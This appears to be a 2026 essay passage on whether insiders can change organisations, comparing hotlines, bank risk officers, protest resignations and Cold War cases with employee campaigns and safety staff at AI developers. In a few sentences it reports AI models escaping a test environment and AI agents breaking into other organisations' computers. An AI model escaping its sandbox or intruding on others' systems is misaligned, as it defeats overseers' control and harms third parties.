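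It is also hard to decide whom to count. *Defining occupational activism in an era of corporate social responsibility*, a 2026 conference paper, warns against using the term "insider activism" too loosely. If a sustainability manager counts as an activist for doing the job she was hired to do, the success rate will be high, but readers will learn little from it about people whose employers disagree with them.

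Even insiders who use savvy tactics often meet opposition from people with an interest in keeping things as they are, and researchers know too little about how these "blockers" work, according to *Driving change from within* (Alt, 2024). *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* lists ridicule and social exclusion among the difficulties insiders face, but also notes that employees understand a company's internal politics better than outside campaigners do.

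Three of the review's authors are still optimistic. In August 2026, Alt and colleagues wrote that ordinary people within a system are often the best equipped to bring about lasting change. They may be right even if most insiders' attempts fail, because outsiders might fail more often.

### Company hotlines

Since 2002, US law has required public companies to offer employees a confidential way to report problems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data on nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 companies. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% concerned business ethics and 8% concerned workplace safety. Fewer than 1% concerned accounting, the subject the law was mainly written to address.

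Stubben and Welch found that companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, the opposite of what we would expect if reports were only a sign of trouble. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they gave figures for lawsuits from an earlier draft. When a company's use of its hotline was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

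This is encouraging because it suggests managers often act on what employees tell them. But the result may partly reflect good management, since executives who encourage people to report problems may also treat their staff better. The study also compares whole companies, so it can't show how many of the two million reports changed anything.

An insider at an AI developer would often be asking a manager to give up revenue now, for example by postponing a model, to prevent a harm that might never happen or that other people would suffer. By contrast, a manager who deals with a harassment complaint can save the company an expensive lawsuit, so he and the employee who reported it both gain.

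### Risk managers at banks

Banks employ people to stop colleagues from taking dangerous risks, so these employees are one of the better comparisons for an AI developer's safety staff. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; final version 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli examined 72 large American banking companies that together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system in 2007.

They scored each company's risk management on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive, whether he or she was among the five best-paid people there, and how the salary compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with experience in finance and whether it met more often than most.

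The outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across all companies and years. When a company's risk management score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was lower by 5.4% to 13.2% of that average, depending on the method. That is equivalent to a fall of roughly 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%.

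During the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, companies that had scored one standard deviation higher beforehand had 10.6% lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these differences because the figures come from simple comparisons between companies.

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more power, in which case the officer gets credit for the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences in culture by comparing each bank with itself over time, and the association between powerful risk officers and lower risk remained. Their further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk did not fully explain it either, though they accept that such changes probably matter.

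The study gives weaker evidence on whether risk managers changed what banks did. Companies with stronger risk management seemed to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer clear once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted more carefully for company size.

Being chief risk officer also did not guarantee influence. The share of the companies that had one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, yet the financial system nearly collapsed that year. Companies that lost heavily in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, so an insider can't count on her company to listen after a bad scare.

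### Officials who resign

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied the resignations of senior American officials in the twentieth century for their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official openly criticized the government between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro reports in his review of the book that only 8.7% of those who resigned did so in protest by this definition. In Britain the figure was 53.8%.

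The Americans had good reason to leave quietly. Only 3% of those who protested ever regained a post as senior as the one they had left, compared with 20% of those who left quietly. In Britain, 45% of protesters did, slightly more than the 42% of quiet leavers. British ministers normally keep their seats in Parliament when they resign, so they still have a job and a public platform.

Shapiro doubted that much could be learned from such statistics. An official who left quietly may have just been tired of Washington, and one who protested may not have returned to government because his party lost the next election. The 8.7% therefore doesn't measure what share of unhappy officials spoke out, because nobody knows how many of the others were unhappy. It also doesn't measure how often protests succeeded. Weisband and Franck thought a protest was good for public debate whether or not the policy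 changed.

Views vary widely on how much such people achieve. Clark recounts that after the 2016 election, some commentators said responsible people had a duty to serve under Trump to restrain him. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, advised conservatives to take jobs in the administration but keep a signed, undated resignation letter in their desks. Five days later, after talking with Trump's team, he withdrew the advice. The legal scholar David Luban calls an official who stays to soften bad policies a "desk mitigator", and points out that this works only where the official has room to push back.

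Clark thinks resignation is most powerful when senior people threaten it together. In January 2021, the leaders of the Justice Department told Trump they would all resign if he replaced the acting attorney general with a colleague of theirs who wanted to help him overturn the election. Trump backed down. A president can easily replace one official, but losing the whole leadership at once would have caused a scandal and left the department barely able to function.

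A threat can also fail. In February 2025, seven federal prosecutors quit over an order to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The government found someone else to sign the request to dismiss them, and a judge dismissed the case in April. The government had asked to be able to revive the case later, but the judge dismissed it permanently, so Adams no longer had to fear that the charges would return.

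Feaver (2017) argues in *Resign in Protest?* that people who want more resignations by military officers exaggerate the benefits and understate the harms. His concern is specific to the military, because a general who provokes a crisis to publicize his disagreement can weaken civilian control of the armed forces. An AI researcher's resignation doesn't carry that danger, but she may overrate its benefits for similar reasons.

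### Shareholders and chief executives

Shareholders who press companies to behave better have left a much more complete record than employees have. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012), a draft of a paper published in 2015, used the files of one large investment firm. Between 1999 and 2009, the firm made 2,152 attempts to influence 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance issues, by letter, telephone and meetings with senior managers. About 18% succeeded, usually after two or three approaches, and took a year and a half on average.

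The investor itself decided when it had succeeded, and recorded each success in its files as a "milestone". One milestone was a technology company's plan to take back and recycle its old products. But Greenpeace had been demanding that the company become greener before the investor first wrote to it. The investor may have made no difference, or it may have helped persuade executives who could ignore Greenpeace but not a shareholder.

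Success rates can also vary greatly between investors. Another activist investor, which approached 660 companies around the world between 2005 and 2014, had a success rate of 59%. It may have been more persuasive, asked for less or counted success more loosely.

After successful attempts in Dimson and colleagues' study, share prices rose 4.4% more than expected over a year. They did not react to unsuccessful attempts. Investors therefore seem to have thought the changes were good for business, which should have made the changes easier to obtain.

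Even chief executives may have less effect on a company than people assume. In a classic 1972 study of 167 large American companies over 20 years, Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor attributed about 15% of the variation in profit margins to changes of leader, and considerably more to the industry and the company itself.

Some of that 15% may be luck. Suppose a company's profits vary at random and its leaders make no difference. If each leader serves for five years, some will still have better averages than others. A five-year average of random results has a fifth of the variance of the yearly results, so leaders would seem to explain about a fifth of the variation in profits. Markus Fitza made this objection in 2014, and researchers still disagree about how much of the estimated effect is real.

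Hospital stays offer a better test, because they take chief executives away for reasons that usually have nothing to do with the company's performance. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, found that Danish companies became less profitable when their chief executive was in hospital, but found no similar effect for other senior executives. A short absence can't show what a company would be like without someone for years, and profit is a poor measure of safety. But the result gives insiders several levels below the chief executive some reason to doubt that they matter a great deal.

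The table compares what each study measured with the position of an employee at an AI developer.

| Evidence | What counts as success | Result | How close to an AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heucher and colleagues, insiders with social or environmental aims | Differs between studies | No rate, mostly small wins | Similar position, but usually easier requests |
| Stubben and Welch, hotline reports | Fewer fines and lawsuits | 3.9% fewer lawsuits the next year with one standard deviation more use (draft figure) | Employees warning managers, but mostly about personnel matters |
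| Ellul and Yerramilli, bank risk management | Smaller losses on the worst trading days | 5.4% to 13.2% smaller with a score one standard deviation higher | Fairly close to a safety team, but measures the team's standing, not one person's effect |
| Weisband and Franck, officials who resigned | None, since they counted protests | 8.7% protested publicly | Similar choice, but much more senior people |
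| Dimson and colleagues, shareholder requests | A milestone recorded by the investor | 18% | Outsiders with votes, asking for changes that tended to be good for business |
| Lieberson and O'Connor, chief executives | Change in profit margins | About 15% of the variation, some of it luck | Far more power than any ordinary insider |

### George Ball and the Vietnam War

George Ball was the second most senior official at the State Department when the United States was deciding whether to fight a major war in Vietnam. In 1961 he warned President Kennedy that sending troops could lead to 300,000 American soldiers in Vietnam within five years. In 1965 he urged President Johnson to limit the force to about 72,000 and look for a negotiated way out.

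Johnson knew Ball's views and let him argue them at length in meetings that July, which is more access than most insiders get. Johnson still sent more troops, and by the end of 1966 there were about 385,000. The other senior advisers favoured escalation, and Johnson feared the political damage of losing a country to communism. Ball left in September 1966 without protesting publicly.

Ball got another chance to persuade Johnson in March 1968, when the president consulted him and other senior figures about the war. Most now advised Johnson to start getting out. A few days later he restricted the bombing and announced he would not run for re-election. By then a huge communist offensive had shaken public confidence, and the new defence secretary had also turned against escalation. Ball may have contributed to the change, but he was making much the same arguments that had failed in 1965.

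Many people would count Ball as proof that insiders can see a disaster coming, but his case also suggests that access is not the main obstacle to changing policy. He had reached a decision-maker, the fourth step in the employee's plan, years before the policy changed. James Thomson, who described the effectiveness trap, even thought Ball's regular dissent made his colleagues more comfortable, because they could feel they had heard the other side.

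### Two scientists and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project. In 1939, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, he drafted Albert Einstein's letter alerting President Roosevelt to the danger. By 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan without warning.

In July he and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public surrender terms, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until 1 August. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later.

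The Allies published surrender terms on 26 July, but the petition did not influence that decision, and the terms did not mention the bomb. Someone who knew only what Szilard had asked for and what happened next might give him some of the credit. Even if Truman had read the petition, he would have had strong reasons to reject it, including that he hoped to end the war quickly and that nearly all his senior advisers supported using the bomb.

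Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project for the same reason as Szilard. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb, he asked to leave. The security services suspected him of being a spy, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons, so they heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb seven months later. It could hardly have influenced colleagues who didn't know why he had gone. He later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Like some of the people who left OpenAI, he may have done far more good after leaving than he could have by staying, but he didn't do it by changing the project he had left.

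### The Challenger launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, changed a decision, but only for a few hours. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, they learned that forecasters expected freezing weather for Challenger's launch the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to seal the rockets' joints. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned managers six months earlier that people could die if the rings failed.

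In a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to "take off his engineering hat" and think like a manager. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

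These engineers probably came very close to preventing the accident. One of the NASA managers who had criticized their advice also said he would not launch against it, so the shuttle would probably have stayed on the ground if Thiokol had held firm. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol had given in to please a major customer.

The engineers' evidence was also incomplete. They could show that the rings had suffered serious damage on the coldest flight, but gas had leaked past them on a warm flight too. NASA in effect wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, but the engineers could only say that nobody had shown it was safe. Safety staff at an AI developer could be in the same position the night before a release.

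After the accident NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint. The engineers had been right about what needed fixing, but their warning alone had not been enough to bring about these changes.

### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. When he visited the army's biological weapons centre, an officer told him that biological weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was the best reason not to develop them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from showing poorer countries a cheaper way to kill on the same scale.

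Meselson spent the next six years making this argument to officials and helped organize a petition that about 5,000 scientists signed. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson sent him papers on biological weapons. That November Nixon renounced these weapons and limited American research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. An international treaty banning both followed in 1972.

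Nixon had other reasons to act. A nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968, and Congress was asking awkward questions. His defence secretary wanted a review of the programme, and many military planners doubted that biological weapons would be much use, because they acted slowly and depended on the weather. Britain had already proposed a treaty. Nixon could also win praise for disarmament by giving up weapons he hardly needed.

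So the programme might well have ended without Meselson, perhaps later or less completely. Even a modest part in ending it would be a remarkable achievement for one person. But he was an outside adviser with a secure job at Harvard, so he could keep making the same argument for years without risking dismissal or the loss of a promotion. Unlike Ball, he was also asking the president to give up something the president did not much want.

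### What range do the figures allow?

These four histories are famous cases rather than a random sample, so the one success among them does not imply that insiders succeed a quarter of the time. In the table, only the shareholders' 18% and the other investor's 59% are successes divided by attempts, and neither figure accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. If half of the companies that changed would have done so regardless, the investors' true success rates were about 9% and 30%.

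These rates may be a reasonable guide for an employee who asks for something modest, such as an extra test that delays nobody. She can't vote as an investor can, but she knows the company better and can ask a colleague in person. Her chance of success could easily be higher than 30% if the colleague has no reason to refuse.

A large request, such as postponing a major release, is much less likely to succeed. If an employee expected more than a 10% chance of making the difference each time she seriously objected, she would be assuming that she could do as well as the first investor while asking for much more. No study here comes close to measuring the true figure, so it could be well under 1%. The invented numbers in the six-step example give her a 6% chance (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) once she has decided to speak, which is near the top of this range.

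The range is too wide to settle whether she should take the job. If she had ten independent chances to change a major decision during her career, a 1% success rate would give her about a 10% chance of changing at least one, while a 10% rate would give her about a 65% chance.

Insiders may succeed in changing AI developers more often than in the older cases, because skilled researchers are scarce, many of their colleagues share their worries, and a group of them leaving together could seriously damage a company. Szilard's colleagues had no such power in July 1945, when the bomb was almost ready and the project could manage without them. Technology workers' campaigns against their own employers are a closer comparison in this respect.

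Other features of AI companies suggest a lower rate of success for insiders. A company that postpones a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks, whereas Nixon could abandon biological weapons without falling behind in anything he cared about. A researcher who fears a more capable system may also have no earlier accident to show anyone, while the Thiokol engineers could point to damaged O-rings from earlier flights.

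The right comparison also depends on what the insider is asking for. A safety researcher might resemble a hotline user when she reports a faulty test, and George Ball when she argues against building the next model at all. If she judges her chances of stopping the model by her success with the test report, she will greatly overestimate them.

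## Have employee protests and resignations changed AI developers?

Staff at AI developers have protested against their employers since at least 2018, so an insider can compare herself with people who are much more like her than shareholders or Cold War officials are. The protesters have won several concessions, but most required their employers to give up little, and the best-known concession lasted less than seven years.

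The table lists prominent campaigns by people acting outside their job duties. Nobody knows how many smaller ones failed without reaching the press, so the share of successes in the table is not a base rate for such campaigns.

| Date | Who took part | What they wanted | What happened | What else may explain it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2018 | About 4,000 Google staff | An end to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and to all work on warfare | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons | Bad publicity and a small contract | Google dropped the pledge in February 2025 |
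| November 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 OpenAI staff | The return of Sam Altman as chief executive and a new board | Altman returned within five days | Microsoft and other investors also wanted him back | Yes |
| April 2024 | Dozens of Google staff | An end to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel's government | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract | – | No concession |
| May 2024 | A few former OpenAI staff | Freedom to criticize the company after leaving | OpenAI dropped the terms that prevented it | Exposure by the news site Vox | No reported reversal |
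| May 2024 | About 200 Google DeepMind staff | An end to military contracts | No reported concession | – | No concession |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI | A right to warn outsiders about risks | OpenAI welcomed debate, and California later protected some whistleblowers by law | Lawmakers had other reasons to act | The law is in force |
| May–June 2026 | OpenAI staff, number unknown | Distance from a political group and a change in lobbying | OpenAI disowned the group's views and backed a stricter bill | Press criticism and election politics | Too early to judge |
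| July 2026 | Over 1,200 staff of several developers | Government help in building tools to slow AI if necessary | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request | Their leaders already agreed | Too early to judge |

### Google and the Pentagon

Project Maven used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When Google's staff learned that the company was helping, about 4,000 of them, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

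This decision is hard to explain without the protest, because Google's executives had hoped the contract would lead to much larger ones. But the contract was small, and the new principles still allowed other military work, so the staff got only part of what they wanted. The Pentagon also continued Maven with other contractors, so the protest affected drone warfare far less than it affected Google.

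In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, and its executives cited global competition over AI as a reason. Google had already become much less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shared with Amazon. A month later, DeepMind staff who objected to military customers limited their protest to a letter, but Google still did not meet their demands.

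Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of such campaigns while the Maven pledge still stood. He attributed their success to a shared culture and the bargaining power of people with scarce skills, and thought future campaigns would depend on both. Neither is permanent, because a company can hire people who don't share the culture, and the staff who won a concession may have left by the time executives want to reverse it.

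### The letter that restored a chief executive

OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

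No other campaign in the table had the support of so large a share of the workforce, and the staff had jobs available elsewhere. Microsoft and other investors also wanted what the staff were asking for. Talks about Altman's return had begun before the letter, so he might have come back anyway. Many of the signers had money at stake, because his removal endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

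The episode is therefore poor evidence that staff can make a developer more cautious. The staff overruled a board that was formally required to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. An insider who remembers only that 700 employees got their way within a week may expect them to help her stop a dangerous release, even though stopping it might lower the value of their shares.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

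Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and warned in its paperwork that those who refused could lose their shares. Kokotajlo refused, risking most of his family's wealth. Vox then exposed the terms, in the same week that the alignment researcher Jan Leike resigned and publicly criticized the company. Altman apologized, and OpenAI said it would drop the terms and release former staff from them.

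One person's refusal may have mattered a lot, because it gave journalists a concrete example of how much OpenAI valued silence. But Vox also had leaked documents, so the story might have come out without him. OpenAI could drop the terms without delaying a product, and keeping them would have scared off job applicants.

In June, 13 current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Six signed anonymously.

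OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The company had also set up an anonymous hotline for staff, but the signers wanted more, since a company can ignore reports to a hotline it runs. A 2025 California law that protects some whistleblowers at large AI developers came closer to what they wanted. The letter may have helped by showing lawmakers that the problem was real, but nobody can say how much.

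### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

A more recent campaign concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour the AI industry. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025 and were supposed to give the same amount in 2026.

OpenAI staff pressed the company's head of global affairs about the group at a tense meeting in May 2026, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI said that no outside political group represented its views. About ten days later, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to donate more.

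Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff. There is good reason to give them some credit, since Brockman himself mentioned the effect on people at the company. But Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that the super PAC had expected the second gift in the first quarter of the year, so it was already late when the May meeting took place. Brockman may have changed his mind before then, perhaps because of earlier staff complaints or criticism from outside the company. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to which some OpenAI staff planned to give more than $200,000, credited pressure from both staff and outside critics.

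The staff had also complained that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. The reversal probably mattered more than the cancelled donation, because Leading the Future had plenty of other money, including $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Transformer also doubts that the June statement was complete. A month earlier, the head of a group affiliated with the super PAC had named OpenAI as one of its four funders. Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever given it or its affiliates any money. Staff therefore got either an accurate description of the existing situation or, if the denial is false, a misleading statement. In both cases, an insider who counts the statement as a change of course overestimates her influence, though she could make a better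 claim for the Illinois bill.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest cross-company campaign came in late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. OpenAI staff supplied 394 of the signatures.

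OpenAI said it agreed and hoped to contribute, and Anthropic said it was glad to see such broad agreement, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). It is hard to call these responses concessions. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter, as had OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Two nonprofits had helped to organize it. A month earlier, Anthropic had itself called for developers to pause together if AI systems began improving themselves too fast for people to manage the risks, according to ČT24's *Zpomalte vývoj AI, volají zaměstnanci předních technologických firem*.

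The request was also easy to accept because the signers asked governments to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask any company to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi praised this wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how soon anyone should act. Some signers otherwise disagreed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

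A more demanding request would have divided researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report that they disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models at all.

In September both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic later gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, "employee-like access", though not to information such as its model designs. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes both arrangements. The July letter may have made these promises easier to make by showing that hundreds of colleagues were worried. But the signers hadn't asked for evaluators,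 and the break-in gave both companies a separate reason to accept them.

That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns. The researchers disputed this and said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they claim that Wang coined the term "pacing" that the July campaign made popular. They also feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

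The firings could make later campaigns harder, whoever is right about them. A thousand people signed a letter that their bosses supported, but fewer may sign one that their bosses oppose if they are unsure what could get them fired.

### Three resignations

Three people resigned publicly from AI developers in 2026 and drew wide attention. None of them can be clearly linked to a company decision.

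Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February with a letter warning that the world was in peril from several crises at once. He made no specific demand of the company. Anthropic loosened its main safety policy later that month, so there was no early sign that his resignation had made it more cautious.

Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same month after two years there, made much more specific objections. She opposed advertising in ChatGPT because users had told it their most private thoughts and advertisers might exploit them in ways nobody yet understood. She suggested subsidizing other users with income from business customers and setting up independent oversight. OpenAI began testing ads on the day she resigned and went ahead with them, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026). This is the clearest failure of the three because she made a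 definite proposal and the company did something else.

The effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is harder to judge. He warned that AI could kill everyone. Within about a week, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development, and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. Amodei had signed the July letter long before Coxon left, though, and Anthropic's commitment probably took more than a few days to prepare. The publicity around the resignation may have affected the timing or the wording.

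Employees have little bargaining power once they have resigned. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless they got what they wanted, so the board could keep them by giving in. Hitzig had already left, and cancelling the ads would not have brought her back. But a company can still lose future recruits. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks pressure on developers has worked remarkably well, partly because the companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys". If he is right, a public resignation could have an effect months later that nobody can trace to it, which also makes it easy for the person who resigned to imagine an effect that never happened.

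Employees who stay to object risk being fired. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

### What engineers feel able to do

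Most objections by technology workers never become campaigns. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. They found that the more of the organization's business a concern called into question, the harder it was to resolve.

When an engineer reported a possible fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, his report led to a full investigation, because everyone already wanted the simulations to be right. When the same engineer objected to a feature that would wrongly deny some people flood insurance, his manager threatened to fire him. Another engineer, at a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself and didn't see how he could raise that concern at all. He imagined that if he told the founders to shut down or lose him, they would answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

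Some engineers did change larger decisions. One refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software because he thought it would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Another worried that a facial recognition project could lead to surveillance. He got it changed to a less worrying version by arguing that the team had too few people for the original, so his managers didn't have to agree with him about surveillance.

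Refusing work or resigning had mixed results. One engineer turned down a contract, but the company hired somebody else, and he felt it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do the job badly. Another resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. A third thought his project could not continue because he had been the only competent developer on it, though people tend to misjudge how much a project depends on them.

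Widder and colleagues recruited volunteers who had ethical concerns and relied on their memories, so the study cannot show how often objections succeed. Two surveys give a rough idea of how engineers see their position. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 123 participants reported ethical issues in software they worked on. About 61% felt that their opinions on such issues were valued, but a quarter of those who answered said they rarely or never felt able to intervene. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

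The first survey is a warning for insiders. An employee can feel that her opinion is valued because her manager listens politely and thanks her, even if the manager then carries on as before.

### Why some demands succeed

Campaigns with more signatures did not reliably achieve more. The 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn" arguably got more than the 200 who signed at DeepMind, and 4,000 people at Google won a pledge that the company later withdrew. The most successful campaigns asked for things their employers could grant without much sacrifice. OpenAI could stop threatening former staff without delaying a model, and Google could give up Maven without giving up its main business.

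Outside pressure helped too. Journalists exposed Maven and the exit agreements, and politicians and reporters were already criticizing Leading the Future before Brockman backed out, so it is hard to tell how much the staff contributed. An employee who leaks a document may start the outside pressure, while one who signs a letter after the story breaks mostly adds to it.

Scarce skills also matter, though the best evidence comes from a wider group of workers. In *No Simple Fix* (2024), Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examined cases from 2008 to 2023 in which AI had harmed workers, looking for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. Workers with expertise or a strong position in the labour market were more likely to see the harm fixed. The workers in these cases were often subject to AI systems, so the finding may not fully apply to the people who build them.

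An AI researcher's expertise may also settle fewer disputes than she hopes. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) argues that harms from AI often arise even when the technology works reliably, because people disagree about what is safe or fair. She can't prove that a company is taking too much risk in the way she can prove that a test is faulty, and her chief executive may think his judgment about risk is as good as hers.

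Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that top researchers should use their scarcity as leverage. If a dozen of them threatened to leave together, a developer would have to negotiate because it could not easily replace them. American law also protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even if they have no union. Staff at rival companies could agree that each group would refuse to build a particular dangerous design if the other group also refused, which would weaken the excuse that somebody else will build it first.

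Nobody has tried this on a frontier developer over a major safety decision. The researchers who would be hardest to replace may not be the ones who worry most about safety, and OpenAI was willing to lose three safety researchers at once. A threat to strike will also be less effective each year if AI systems take over much of the research, as the developers intend.

### What does one more signature add?

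An insider might count her ability to join such campaigns as a reason for taking the job. A simple model shows how much that is worth. Suppose executives will give in if at least 1,000 employees sign a letter. An employee thinks the number of *other* signers could be anything from 500 to 1,499, with every number equally likely. The campaign then has a 50% chance without her. Her signature changes the outcome only if exactly 999 others sign, and the chance of that is

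*1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1%*

So she raises the campaign's chance from 50% to 50.1%. If there is an even chance that the company would have made the same decision without any letter, her contribution falls to about 0.05 percentage points. (All these figures are invented.)

Her signature matters even less when the result isn't close, as was probably true of the OpenAI letter in November 2023.

Real executives probably have no exact threshold, and they consider who signed as well as how many did. A chief scientist's signature will worry them more than a new recruit's. The first few signatures may also matter more than the last few hundred, because they make it safer for others to sign. But every early signer can believe that the rest followed because of her, which must be false for most of them.

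Organizing helps the campaign more than signing alone. If the same employee also persuades 20 colleagues to sign, and none of them would have signed otherwise, she adds 21 signatures and raises the campaign's chance of success by 2.1 percentage points. If half of them would have signed anyway, she adds 11 signatures and 1.1 points. She will easily remember the 20 conversations but find it much harder to know which ten made no difference.

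Signing can still be worthwhile, since it takes a few minutes and carries little risk when the company approves. A single refusal can have far more effect if the work depends on the person refusing, as seems to have been true of the engineer with the hospital update. But few people at a company with thousands of staff are in that position, and a manager can often reassign the task the same day.

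## Have safety staff changed what AI developers train and release?

A safety researcher should find it easier to influence a release than an engineer who signs a letter against her employer, because reporting that a model has failed a test is part of the researcher's job. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models and interrupted training for safety reasons. But most of these decisions came after the companies' own AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, so it is hard to tell how much the safety staff contributed.

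### How a safety team can affect a decision

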